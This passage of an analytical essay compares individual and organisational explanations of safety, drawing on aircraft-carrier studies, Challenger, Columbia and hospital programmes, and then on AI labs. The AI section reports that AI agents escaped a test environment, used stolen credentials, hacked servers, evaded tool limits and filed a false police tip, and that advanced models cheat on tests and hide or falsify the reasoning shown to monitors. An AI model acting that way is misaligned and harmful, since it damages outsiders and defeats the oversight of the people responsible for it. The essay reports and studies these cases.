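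Xu and colleagues' other findings give the individualist less support. Employees who described themselves as conscientious also rated their own behaviour as safer, but their self-rated conscientiousness had zero correlation with supervisors' ratings of how well they followed safety rules. Team climate did predict the supervisors' ratings. However, the team averages were so unreliable that other researchers would need to repeat the study before anyone relied on it.

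Climate can still prevent accidents only by changing people's attention or effort. Wallace and Chen (2006), in *A multilevel integration of personality, climate, self-regulation, and performance*, studied 254 employees in 50 work groups. Both group climate and individual conscientiousness predicted how employees regulated their own work, including how far they concentrated on getting things done or on avoiding mistakes. These ways of working in turn predicted how their supervisors rated them. The findings are consistent with the first step of the reductive argument, that an organisation acts only through its members.

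### What each side may claim

The individualist can claim that personality makes a real difference to safety at work, and that careful people may improve their team's climate as well as acting more safely themselves. This research does not count against the view that a group consists only of individuals and their relations, since climate scores come from individuals' answers. It also does not show that groups have virtues of their own. A team might report a good climate merely because its supervisor threatens to dismiss anyone who skips a check.

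The collectivist can claim that personality tests alone leave out much of what an assessor needs to know. Climate perceptions predict behaviour better than personality traits do, and they concern what managers, supervisors and colleagues do about safety. Zohar's experiment also showed that an organisation can improve its climate without replacing its staff. This is evidence against explaining or assessing an organisation's safety solely from traits that people carry from one organisation to another, but not against an individualism that counts roles and relations as facts about individuals.

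Neither side can apply these correlations directly to AI labs. Most of the studies count injuries such as cuts and falls, which happen often enough to compare and usually hurt the workers themselves. The worst harms from an AI model would mostly fall on people outside the lab, and could be unprecedented. Testers might then sincerely report an excellent safety climate while all overlooking the same danger, with no record of past injuries from which they could learn of it.

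## High-reliability organisations and organisational accidents

Disasters are too rare to study with the statistical methods that researchers use for common injuries such as cuts and falls. To learn how organisations prevent disasters, researchers have instead studied a few organisations closely, some because they face constant danger but rarely come to harm, and others because they had a disaster.

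A high-reliability organisation is one that runs hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. The idea comes from the University of California, Berkeley, where the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin began to study such organisations in 1984. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, La Porte, a former Marine Corps pilot, arranged the team's fieldwork on two US Navy aircraft carriers. The team also studied air traffic control and a Californian utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, including its power grid and Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

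### The Berkeley studies

The project began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson*. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that managers from all three organisations felt they faced the same challenges. The team preferred long observation to questionnaires, because researchers can write good questions only if they already know roughly how a place works. The team followed the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, under four captains in all, through training off California and across the Pacific to the South China Sea.

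*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how people from different units on an aircraft carrier continually argue and bargain over the next day's flights, seldom needing a senior officer to settle the matter. Carriers have a steep formal hierarchy, and the researchers had expected constant orders and salutes. On the flight deck, even the most junior sailor has a duty to stop flights on seeing a danger, without asking anyone first. Nobody punishes a sailor who stops them by mistake, and officers often publicly congratulate one who was right.

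In all three organisations, Roberts writes, superiors make routine decisions, but in an emergency whoever knows most takes over, regardless of rank. Staff also train continually, check one another's work, and pass on urgent information through more than one channel. The carriers had twenty kinds of communication device, including radios and telephones powered by the speaker's voice.

### Landing an aircraft on a carrier

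An aircraft lands on a carrier by catching a steel cable with a hook on its tail. Below deck, four arresting-gear engines control how hard the cables pull, and crews must set them for each aircraft's weight and speed. The cable can tear out the hook if the engine is set for too heavy an aircraft, and the aircraft may roll off the end of the deck if the setting is too light.

Separate crews in different compartments set the four engines by hand. People in the control tower and beside the landing area repeat the settings over the ship's communication network, where up to a dozen others may be listening. The talk sounds like chatter to an outsider. Rochlin and colleagues noticed that experienced listeners react almost instantly to anything that doesn't fit the routine, even though they don't follow every word.

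By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had landed 250,000 aircraft, which took about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting. Experienced crew members thought that six or seven serious errors had occurred in the whole fleet over twenty years. Rochlin and colleagues put the rate of uncorrected errors with serious consequences at about one in a million settings.

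Nobody knows how often a crew first sets an engine wrongly, because the Navy kept no record of errors that somebody corrected. But a rate of one uncorrected error in a million doesn't require exceptional people. If crews made a mistake once in a thousand settings, and three independent listeners each missed one mistake in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors would be 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a million. If the listeners stopped paying attention because each relied on the others, the rate would rise to one in a thousand, even though the engine crews were just as skilled. The separate compartments also help keep the crews from sharing a blind spot, since only the tower could mislead all four at once.

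### Collective mind

Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, used aircraft carrier flight decks to explain how a group can be more reliable than its members. They define collective mind as "a pattern of heedful interrelations of actions in a social system". They say people contribute their own actions, picture how these connect with everybody else's, and adjust what they do to suit the joint task. For example, someone setting an arresting-gear engine pictures the approaching pilot and the people listening, and reports the setting clearly enough for them to check it, even if saying nothing would be quicker.

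People can do each of these things with more or less heed, a term Weick and Roberts take from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Acting with heed means acting attentively, carefully and with a purpose in mind. Weick and Roberts argue that people make fewer errors as they relate their actions to one another more heedfully. They also distinguish how heedfully a group works together from how long it has done so, which means old friends could coordinate badly and a new crew could coordinate well.

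The landing sequence supports their view that heedful interrelating is a property of relations. Catching a wrong setting this way takes two people, one who announces it and another who knows what the announcement should have been. Even the best listener in the fleet would catch fewer mistakes on a ship whose routine he didn't know. But individuals still have to pay attention, and a dozen bored people on the network wouldn't protect anyone. The example is therefore evidence against explaining a landing by the separate carefulness of each sailor, but it gives no reason to believe in a mind beyond those of the individual crew members.

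An individualist could cite Weick's study of the 1949 forest fire at Mann Gulch, Montana, which killed 13 firefighters. Weick suggested that each member of a group can keep the whole system of roles in their head, take over a role that somebody has left, and use the imagined group as a guide when alone. If so, each member has the pattern in their own mind. However, each sailor remembers how the jobs on his particular ship fit together, and much of that knowledge would be useless to him in another job.

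A weakness of the theory is that heed is hard to measure separately from its results. If observers call a crew heedful because it makes few errors, its heedfulness can't explain why it makes so few. A fair test would have to rate each crew's heed before counting its errors.

### Five processes

Weick returned to the subject with two colleagues. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, describe five processes by which people in these organisations keep small errors from growing into catastrophes:

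- *Preoccupation with failure*: people treat a near miss as a sign of trouble in the whole system, and regard the complacency that follows success as a failure too.
- *Reluctance to simplify*: they keep several interpretations of a problem alive, and check one another's conclusions even when a colleague seems sure.
- *Sensitivity to operations*: they maintain a shared, up-to-date picture of what is happening now.
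- *Commitment to resilience*: they prepare to contain surprises that nobody foresaw, often through informal groups that form around a problem and dissolve when it is over.
- *Underspecification of structures*: they let decisions move to whoever has the relevant knowledge. Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed this "deference to expertise".

Most of these sound like attitudes a careful person might bring to any job. Whether people act on them depends a good deal on what happens to those who do. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld describe a sailor whose superiors commended him for reporting a lost tool, even though his report grounded every aircraft until someone found it, and an engineer who received champagne after admitting a costly error. They also cite a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson in which better-led nursing units reported more errors, because nurses there felt able to talk about them. A nurse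 who reports mistakes in one of these units might therefore hide them in a worse-led one.

### A crew that keeps changing

According to Rochlin and colleagues, almost the entire crew of an aircraft carrier changes about every forty months, and half of the officers leave each year. Many of the sailors are about twenty and had never seen an aircraft close up before they joined. Yet the ships continue to land aircraft safely. If their reliability came from the particular people aboard, it should have disappeared when those people left.

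Written rules explain less of this than one might expect. The Navy's manuals describe individual tasks in great detail but rarely explain how to fit them together, and a senior chief told the researchers that the written guidance "rarely helps when you really need it". Probably nobody in the Navy knows every task on a carrier. The crew of the *Carl Vinson* could not supply the nearly complete information about the ship's operations that a computer system on trial there needed.

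Crews preserve this knowledge mainly by teaching it. Chief petty officers, who are senior enlisted specialists, spend many years in one trade and move between similar ships. Many officers have served on other carriers. Because people leave at different times, somebody aboard can always show a newcomer what to do, and everyone except the most junior is both teacher and pupil. Rochlin and colleagues think turnover even helps, because young officers arrive with new ideas, old chiefs defend the traditional way, and in arguing they both re-examine procedures that a settled crew would take for granted.

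An individualist can reply that the chiefs are individuals and the ships depend on them. Rochlin and colleagues more or less agree, because they urge the Navy to retain experienced people, "particularly among the chiefs". Selection also matters. Air traffic control and electric utilities choose their staff carefully and keep them for a long time. The Navy relies less on choosing recruits, but it does choose whom to promote. A flight-deck chief said that "the ones that get it we make POs [petty officers]", while the rest serve out their time.

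This reply is good, but it doesn't restore the claim that portable traits, the ones people carry from one setting to another, explain the record. One deck petty officer told the researchers that aboard ship he was responsible for the lives of his gang, but in civilian life he was "the kind of guy you wouldn't like to meet on a dark street". A recruiter who judged him by his life ashore would probably have turned him away.

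New ships are a rough test of what keeps a crew reliable. The first crew of a new carrier has the Navy's ranks, manuals and basic training, and many of its members have served elsewhere, but it has no shared experience of that ship. A member of the Berkeley team watched one such crew struggle even to arrange the aircraft on deck. Crews need many weeks of practice before they can handle aircraft at full speed. When the Navy cut one carrier's practice period by two weeks to save money, the risks to people and equipment visibly increased. Good recruits and manuals were evidently not enough without practice together, as one would expect if crews stay reliable because their members teach one another.

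### Normal accidents

While the Berkeley group was beginning its fieldwork, the sociologist Charles Perrow published a much more pessimistic theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some technologies will eventually produce catastrophes whoever runs them, because they are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small failures can interact in ways nobody foresaw and operators can't understand in time. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next and there is little slack for stopping it. A nuclear reactor has both features, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department rarely spreads quickly to others.

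Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. Another instrument seemed to show that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Each of their decisions made sense given what they could see.

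Perrow thought better organisation could not solve the problem, because complexity and tight coupling call for opposite arrangements. People near a complex system need the freedom to investigate and improvise, but in a tightly coupled system they need to follow central instructions immediately, and no organisation can fully do both. Adding safety devices may make things worse, since each is another part that can fail or mislead operators. Perrow therefore recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

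If Perrow is right, neither the staff's character nor the organisation's procedures will make such a technology permanently safe. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld answer that attentive people can change the conditions he describes by coming to understand more of the system's complexity and by loosening its coupling, which they do by interrupting a process before it gets out of control. The carriers' way of working may also offer a way around his dilemma, since authority is centralised during routine work and moves to the people on the spot when events speed up.

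Perrow held that accidents in such systems were inevitable but did not claim they were frequent, so a long safe record can't refute him. Comparing the two theories required looking at how often an organisation had come close to disaster and why it had escaped.

### Close calls with nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used military records, many of them newly declassified, to study how the organisations in charge of thousands of US nuclear weapons had gone decades without an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war. Their safety history looked like an outstanding success for high reliability.

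He found many close calls. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also alerted other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they thought war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, and stopped them.

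Other cases supported Perrow's warning about safety devices. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact with the radar meant an attack or a technical fault. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost both the radar and the aircraft whose crew was supposed to report the cause.

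Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the records better. He also found that the military often learned little from its close calls, because officers had reasons to protect their units' reputations and secrecy kept outsiders from asking questions. La Porte objected that Sagan had attributed to the Berkeley group a more optimistic theory than it had put forward.

Most of these incidents can support either side. The fighters at Volk Field stayed on the ground because an alert officer acted in time, and a defender of high reliability could say this is how a good organisation catches its errors. Perrow's supporters would reply that nobody had planned for him to do it. The case is clearer on the narrower question of whether the people or the arrangements explain the danger. The guard and the pilots all behaved as they should have, and the danger came from how somebody had connected two alarms.

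### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings stiffened by the cold had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold weather. Managers at NASA disputed this advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred among themselves and approved the launch.

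In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the managers who approved the launch had followed the rules, and that the mistake had developed over years. When she began her research, she had expected to find that they broke the rules to keep to a schedule. The engineers had designed the booster joints on the assumption that hot gas would not damage the sealing rings. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, they found a damaged ring. They investigated, calculated that a ring could survive worse damage, noted that each joint had a second ring as a backup, and formally accepted the risk. They repeated these steps when later flights came back with more damage.

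Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people who follow the rules gradually come to accept warning signs they would once have found unacceptable. Each safe return seemed to confirm the engineers' calculations, but it was weak evidence. The shuttle programme had completed 24 safe flights before *Challenger*'s last. Even if the chance of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 50 on every flight, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 0.98²⁴, or about 62 per cent.

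An individualist can point out that some people saw the danger. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his managers in writing six months earlier that the joint could cause a catastrophe, and he argued against the launch that evening. On this view, braver managers might have backed him, and Vaughan's account makes the decision look more inevitable than it was.

But Boisjoly's warning also shows how little one conscientious person could do under that procedure. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, first supported the engineers. He changed his mind after a senior colleague asked him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund later testified that NASA usually wanted proof that a rocket was ready, but that night he felt he had to prove that it wasn't. His engineers had worrying evidence but no proof. Under the usual burden of proof, the same evidence would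 have stopped the launch. Similarly, a reviewer who is slow to respond delays a release only if the rules require everyone to sign off.

### Columbia, 17 years later

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. NASA had originally required that no debris hit the shuttle, but the board that investigated the accident found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights for which it had usable pictures. The shuttles had always returned, and managers had come to regard foam damage as a maintenance problem.

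Engineers who saw the launch film asked for pictures of the wing while *Columbia* was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. According to the board, the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had in 1986. One of the *Columbia* engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email protesting against the decision but never sent it.

Many of the people involved had been replaced in the 17 years between the accidents, so the characters of those who approved the *Challenger* launch can't easily explain the similarity. However, the board's report does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because she joined the board's staff and helped write its comparison of the accidents. The pattern may also have returned partly because NASA's new managers, like nearly everyone, found repeated success reassuring, and recruiters could not have screened out that tendency.

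NASA had also changed its organisation after *Challenger*, notably by setting up a new safety office, but the pattern returned. The board found that safety staff still depended on funding from the shuttle programme they were supposed to check. An assessor who looked only at NASA's organisation chart, or only at the characters of its safety staff, would have missed this.

### Cases chosen for how they ended

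Nearly all of this evidence comes from organisations that researchers chose because of their results. Roberts admits that most research on high reliability still "selects on the dependent variable", meaning it starts from organisations that researchers already believe to be reliable. If researchers find constant training on every reliable ship, they still don't know whether unreliable ships train just as much. Accident research has the same problem in reverse, because it starts from failures. Engineers in many successful projects probably also accept small departures from the original design, but researchers rarely study those projects.

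Roberts tells a story, probably invented, that illustrates the difficulty. An officer inspecting an artillery crew noticed that one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched whenever the gun fired. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the First World War explained that the man was holding the horses. An observer who copied everything a successful crew did would also copy this gesture, though it no longer served a purpose.

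A comparison over time avoids part of this problem. Flight Safety Australia reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. More careful sailors can't alone explain a drop that large. But the Navy also had far fewer aircraft by 2015, and it had introduced angled decks, better landing lights and radar control of approaches, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from the way crews work together.

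Despite its record in landing aircraft, the *Enterprise* ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues suggest that a demanding exercise was partly to blame. Roberts observed that the people who steer a carrier work under more formal rules than the flight deck crew, and thought that they too would benefit from the freedom to stop operations. This is only one grounding, and different people do the two jobs. Still, the case shows that being reliable at one task doesn't make a whole ship reliable, and the Berkeley group mostly studied single parts of larger organisations.

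### Reliable but unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises a different objection. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both Perrow and the Berkeley group for confusing reliability with safety. Something is reliable if it keeps doing what its designers specified, and safe if it doesn't cause harm. A part can meet its specification and still contribute to an accident. Leveson has used the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 even though its legs and software each worked as specified. The legs probably sent a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still high above the ground.

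The same can happen with people. NASA's engineers reliably carried out the reviews required before each shuttle flight, and repeatedly approved a dangerous joint. A group whose members all carefully perform an agreed task is protected only if it is the right task. Evaluators, for example, could test thoroughly for other dangers and still miss the most important one because they never tested for it.

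Leveson and colleagues also doubt that the Berkeley cases are the tightly coupled systems that worried Perrow. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart, and anyone on a carrier's deck can stop the flights, so there is often time to correct an error. If this is right, the Berkeley group's findings do not refute Perrow, because they show how people run dangerous systems built with enough slack. That slack may partly explain why the systems are safe.

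### Hospitals that copied the practices

Hospitals have tried to become high-reliability organisations, mostly by training and reorganising the staff they already have. If this works, it is stronger evidence than case studies that an organisation's practices matter. The results look impressive at first. In a 2019 review, the US Department of Veterans Affairs' Evidence Synthesis Program reported that serious safety events had fallen by 55 to 100 per cent after the four most comprehensive programmes.

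A popular claim in online discussions of AI safety is that a group of hospitals cut such events to zero in nine years. The claim goes back to Genesis Health System, a hospital group in Iowa. In *Implementation of a patient safety program at a tertiary health system*, Cropper, Harb and colleagues (2018) summarise their result more modestly as "a steady drop" over nine years. The researchers, most of whom worked for Genesis, credit the programme because events became rarer as its parts came into use. These parts included safety coaches, regular safety meetings and rewards for staff who caught errors.

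The 2019 review rated the evidence as weak, and none of the studies it covered compared a programme with similar hospitals that lacked one over the same period. Without that comparison, a fall in serious events could be due to chance. A hospital that averages four serious events a year will by chance have seven or more in about one year out of nine. If it starts a programme after such a year, it should expect a fall of over 40 per cent even if the programme does nothing. Improvements might also come from extra spending. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio raised its budget for quality improvement from $690,000 to $3.3 million during its programme, and its staff for this work from 8 to 33.

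More recent research is only a little stronger. Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, found eleven studies published since 2016, only one of which compared hospitals that had introduced a programme with hospitals that had not. Some of the others reported good results. For example, the rate of serious events at 32 children's hospitals fell by 32 per cent between 2012 and 2015, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 days of patient care, but that study had no comparison group.

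Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021) surveyed 25 children's hospital organisations for *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*. They found no clear link between the organisations' overall scores for high-reliability practice and serious harm to patients, but those that scored higher on safety culture had less harm. This one link could be due to chance, because the study tested several scores on few hospitals. Safer hospitals may also find it easier to build a good culture.

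The only comparison comes from the VA's own hospitals. *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework* (Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 hospitals that began a programme in 2019 with 121 others. Staff at the 18 hospitals came to report more events and close calls, and their ratings of openness about errors improved more than at the others. Morales and colleagues report that recorded less serious harm rose slightly at these hospitals and fell at the others, but that events that killed or permanently injured patients did not differ significantly.

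The rise in recorded harm could reflect better reporting, since nurses in Edmondson's better-led units also reported more errors. The comparison supports only limited conclusions about the worst events. The VA picked the 18 hospitals partly because they were already safer and had more committed leaders, so they had less room to improve. The other 121 hospitals started the same programme in 2020 and 2021, so the later years compare hospitals that began early with hospitals that began late. The worst events are also rare enough that even a useful programme might not produce a visible difference within four years.

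## AI labs: staff concerns and company conduct

An aircraft carrier lands the same few kinds of aircraft thousands of times a year, but an AI lab trains a new kind of model every few months, so what keeps a carrier safe may not work in a lab. The labs' troubles over the past year are also some direct evidence on whether their conduct follows from the character of their members.

### From carriers to labs

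*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) made an early case for copying aircraft carriers and other high-reliability organisations. It argued that only such organisations should use AI for dangerous work. One of its examples was a trial of facial recognition by police in South Wales at 15 public events. The system picked out 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants but raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its alarms were wrong. Dietterich thought a police force could still use such a system reliably if staff checked every alarm. An American officer with the same software in a body camera, facing someone who might be armed, could not check anything, so the same error rate could do far more harm.

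Dietterich focused mainly on organisations that use AI. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues applied similar ideas to the companies that build it. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, they listed organisational failure as one of four main sources of catastrophe and urged labs to develop a strong safety culture.

There are reasons to doubt that labs can do this the way carriers and airlines did. Safety cultures usually grow up around routines such as checklists and drills, which deal with dangers people already know. Nobody can write a checklist for an ability that no model has had before, and experts disagree about which dangers are serious. People also take more care when they could be hurt themselves, as a sailor on a flight deck could be. The victims of a dangerous model would mostly be strangers to the people who built it.

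Many AI researchers come from universities, where few people expect their work to do harm, or from start-ups that value speed. If most of the people a lab hires don't care about safety, management may not be able to create a safety culture. This is an individualist's argument, and the Navy's experience is only a partial answer to it. Ordinary twenty-year-olds become careful sailors on aircraft carriers, but they join crews in which experienced chiefs already enforce the standards. A lab that has doubled in size in a year has few people who could do that.

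Labs used to have few accidents to learn from, but now they have plenty. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a testing environment. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task.

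Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, agree that labs should learn from high-reliability organisations but warn against treating safety culture as a component to install. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers talk about culture as if it were an operating system. Culture affects which actions staff regard as legitimate, such as objecting to a senior colleague's plan as a junior tester. But such objections can stop something only if the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat them as decisive instead of debating each one.

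A lab might appoint an official critic for every release. Kroll and colleagues think this achieves little if the critic lacks independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over the decision. They describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found in its own test that rising interest rates would endanger the bank, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. Interest rates rose, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

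Their most encouraging example comes from large technology companies, which use "error budgets" to keep their services running. A team decides in advance how much downtime it will tolerate. If the target is 99.9 per cent availability, the budget for a 30-day month is about 43 minutes. Once the team has used that up, new features have to wait. Leaders can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review afterwards.

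This shows that software companies can accept a rule that delays launches, but the rule serves their long-term interest because downtime annoys paying customers. A lab has a weaker commercial reason to withhold a model that its customers want but that might harm others, and Kroll and colleagues think outside pressure such as regulation may be necessary in that case. Their evidence is limited too, because it comes largely from disasters and so has the selection problem that affects all such research. They also reject the focus on hypothetical future AI that motivates much of the labs' own safety work.

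### Unintended actions at Anthropic

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic published three accounts of misbehaviour by its models. All three give the company's version of events, though they include much that embarrasses it.

The second, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes four occasions on which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The same outside partner had built all four tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. The mistake resembles the wrongly wired alarm at Volk Field, where nobody who responded to the signal had been careless.

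Anthropic had found three of these cases by July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) with the help of an AI agent. The search missed a batch that contained the fourth case, from January. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They found it because they had to prepare records for an outsider, and there is no reason to think they had become more careful since July.

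Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. At a minute each, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read that many. Even conscientious staff can't check so many records by hand, so they have to put their care into designing the search. Having Claude review Claude also risks shared blind spots, since the reviewer may not flag an action it would have taken itself.

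Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers less serious misconduct. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

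According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a police tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The police system treated the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

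Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Anthropic published its account two days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

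Nobody at Anthropic wanted its model to invent a witness. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited actions that included logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They "did not rule out form submissions". Whoever wrote them had thought about harm, but a list of forbidden actions allows any action its author did not foresee. A list of permitted actions, such as reading and clicking links, would have excluded the tip even if nobody had foreseen it. As with the two review rules, equally careful people could have written either list.

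The character of Anthropic's leaders doesn't explain the gap in the instructions very well, because they have warned about the dangers of AI for years. It may help explain the delay, since leaders who worried more about what tests might do to outsiders could have put more effort into checking test records. After the incident, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour, a precaution it could have taken in June.

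Leaders' attitudes may also affect what a company discloses. Koch and two co-authors (2026) complain in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept quiet about at least one other incident for weeks until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. The three writers are not neutral, since they help AI whistleblowers and want stronger outside control of the labs. If their account is right, OpenAI was less forthcoming than Anthropic. But outsiders waited weeks to hear from both companies, which have different leaders, so leaders' attitudes are probably not the only reason for the delays.

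### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signatures show that a large group inside the industry wanted somebody to be able to slow this development down, but they don't establish what most of the staff wanted, because the companies employ many thousands of people.

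Addressing the government made sense because a lab could control only its own pace, even if all its staff and executives agreed. If it slowed down alone, its competitors might take its customers and build equally dangerous models anyway.

The leaders soon said similar things in public. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Altman and other rival executives supported him. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training, but he opposed a general pause. Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Meanwhile, both companies continued to build stronger models.

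If the executives meant what they said, their wishes alone don't explain the pace. They would presumably slow down under an agreement that also bound their competitors, but not without one, much as the same four reviewers would release a model under one rule and wait under another. Olson's point about groups applies to companies too, since each lab has reason to let the others slow down first.

A sceptic may doubt that the signatories meant it, since a chief executive risks little by calling for limits on everybody, and strict rules could hurt smaller competitors more. A company would be more convincing if it slowed down alone, to its own disadvantage. Anthropic has done this on a modest scale by delaying the training of its next model, so a leader's disposition can make some difference even without an agreement. But a delay of weeks is much less than the industry-wide control the signatories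 had asked for.

### Doubts about the strongest models

Four months after the letter, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models. Her report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, some of them outside the two companies.

According to these sources, the models had proved difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models find more ways to pass by cheating. Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out before they act, but the most advanced models reportedly sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the monitors. If so, careful staff offer less protection than they used to. Conscientious testers depend on the evidence they are given,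 and if a model has falsified it, a whole panel of them could approve a dangerous model in good faith.

The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

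OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

Both sides of this exchange are hard to check. The spokespeople are paid to reassure the public. Employees who criticise their employer have good reason to stay anonymous, but worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so readers can't tell from the number of sources how common the worry is.

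Up to the time of the report, the companies had not released their strongest models, so their conduct on release, at least, was consistent with what the doubters wanted. Less than a week later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The executives may have listened to their staff or reached the same conclusion independently. One could tell which only if the executives wanted to release a model that most of the staff thought dangerous. At both companies, a few executives would usually make that decision, and most of the doubters could argue against it but would have no vote.

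Anthropic is right about internal models, and this limits what any control over releases can achieve. Mills writes that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. A scrupulous reviewer with an absolute veto over releases could not have prevented it, because nobody had proposed a release.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details, but said its work required a high degree of trust.

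The researchers dispute this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak had been a point of contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the reason was how he had communicated with it. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. According to Koch, Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had given her access to, and reported it within minutes.

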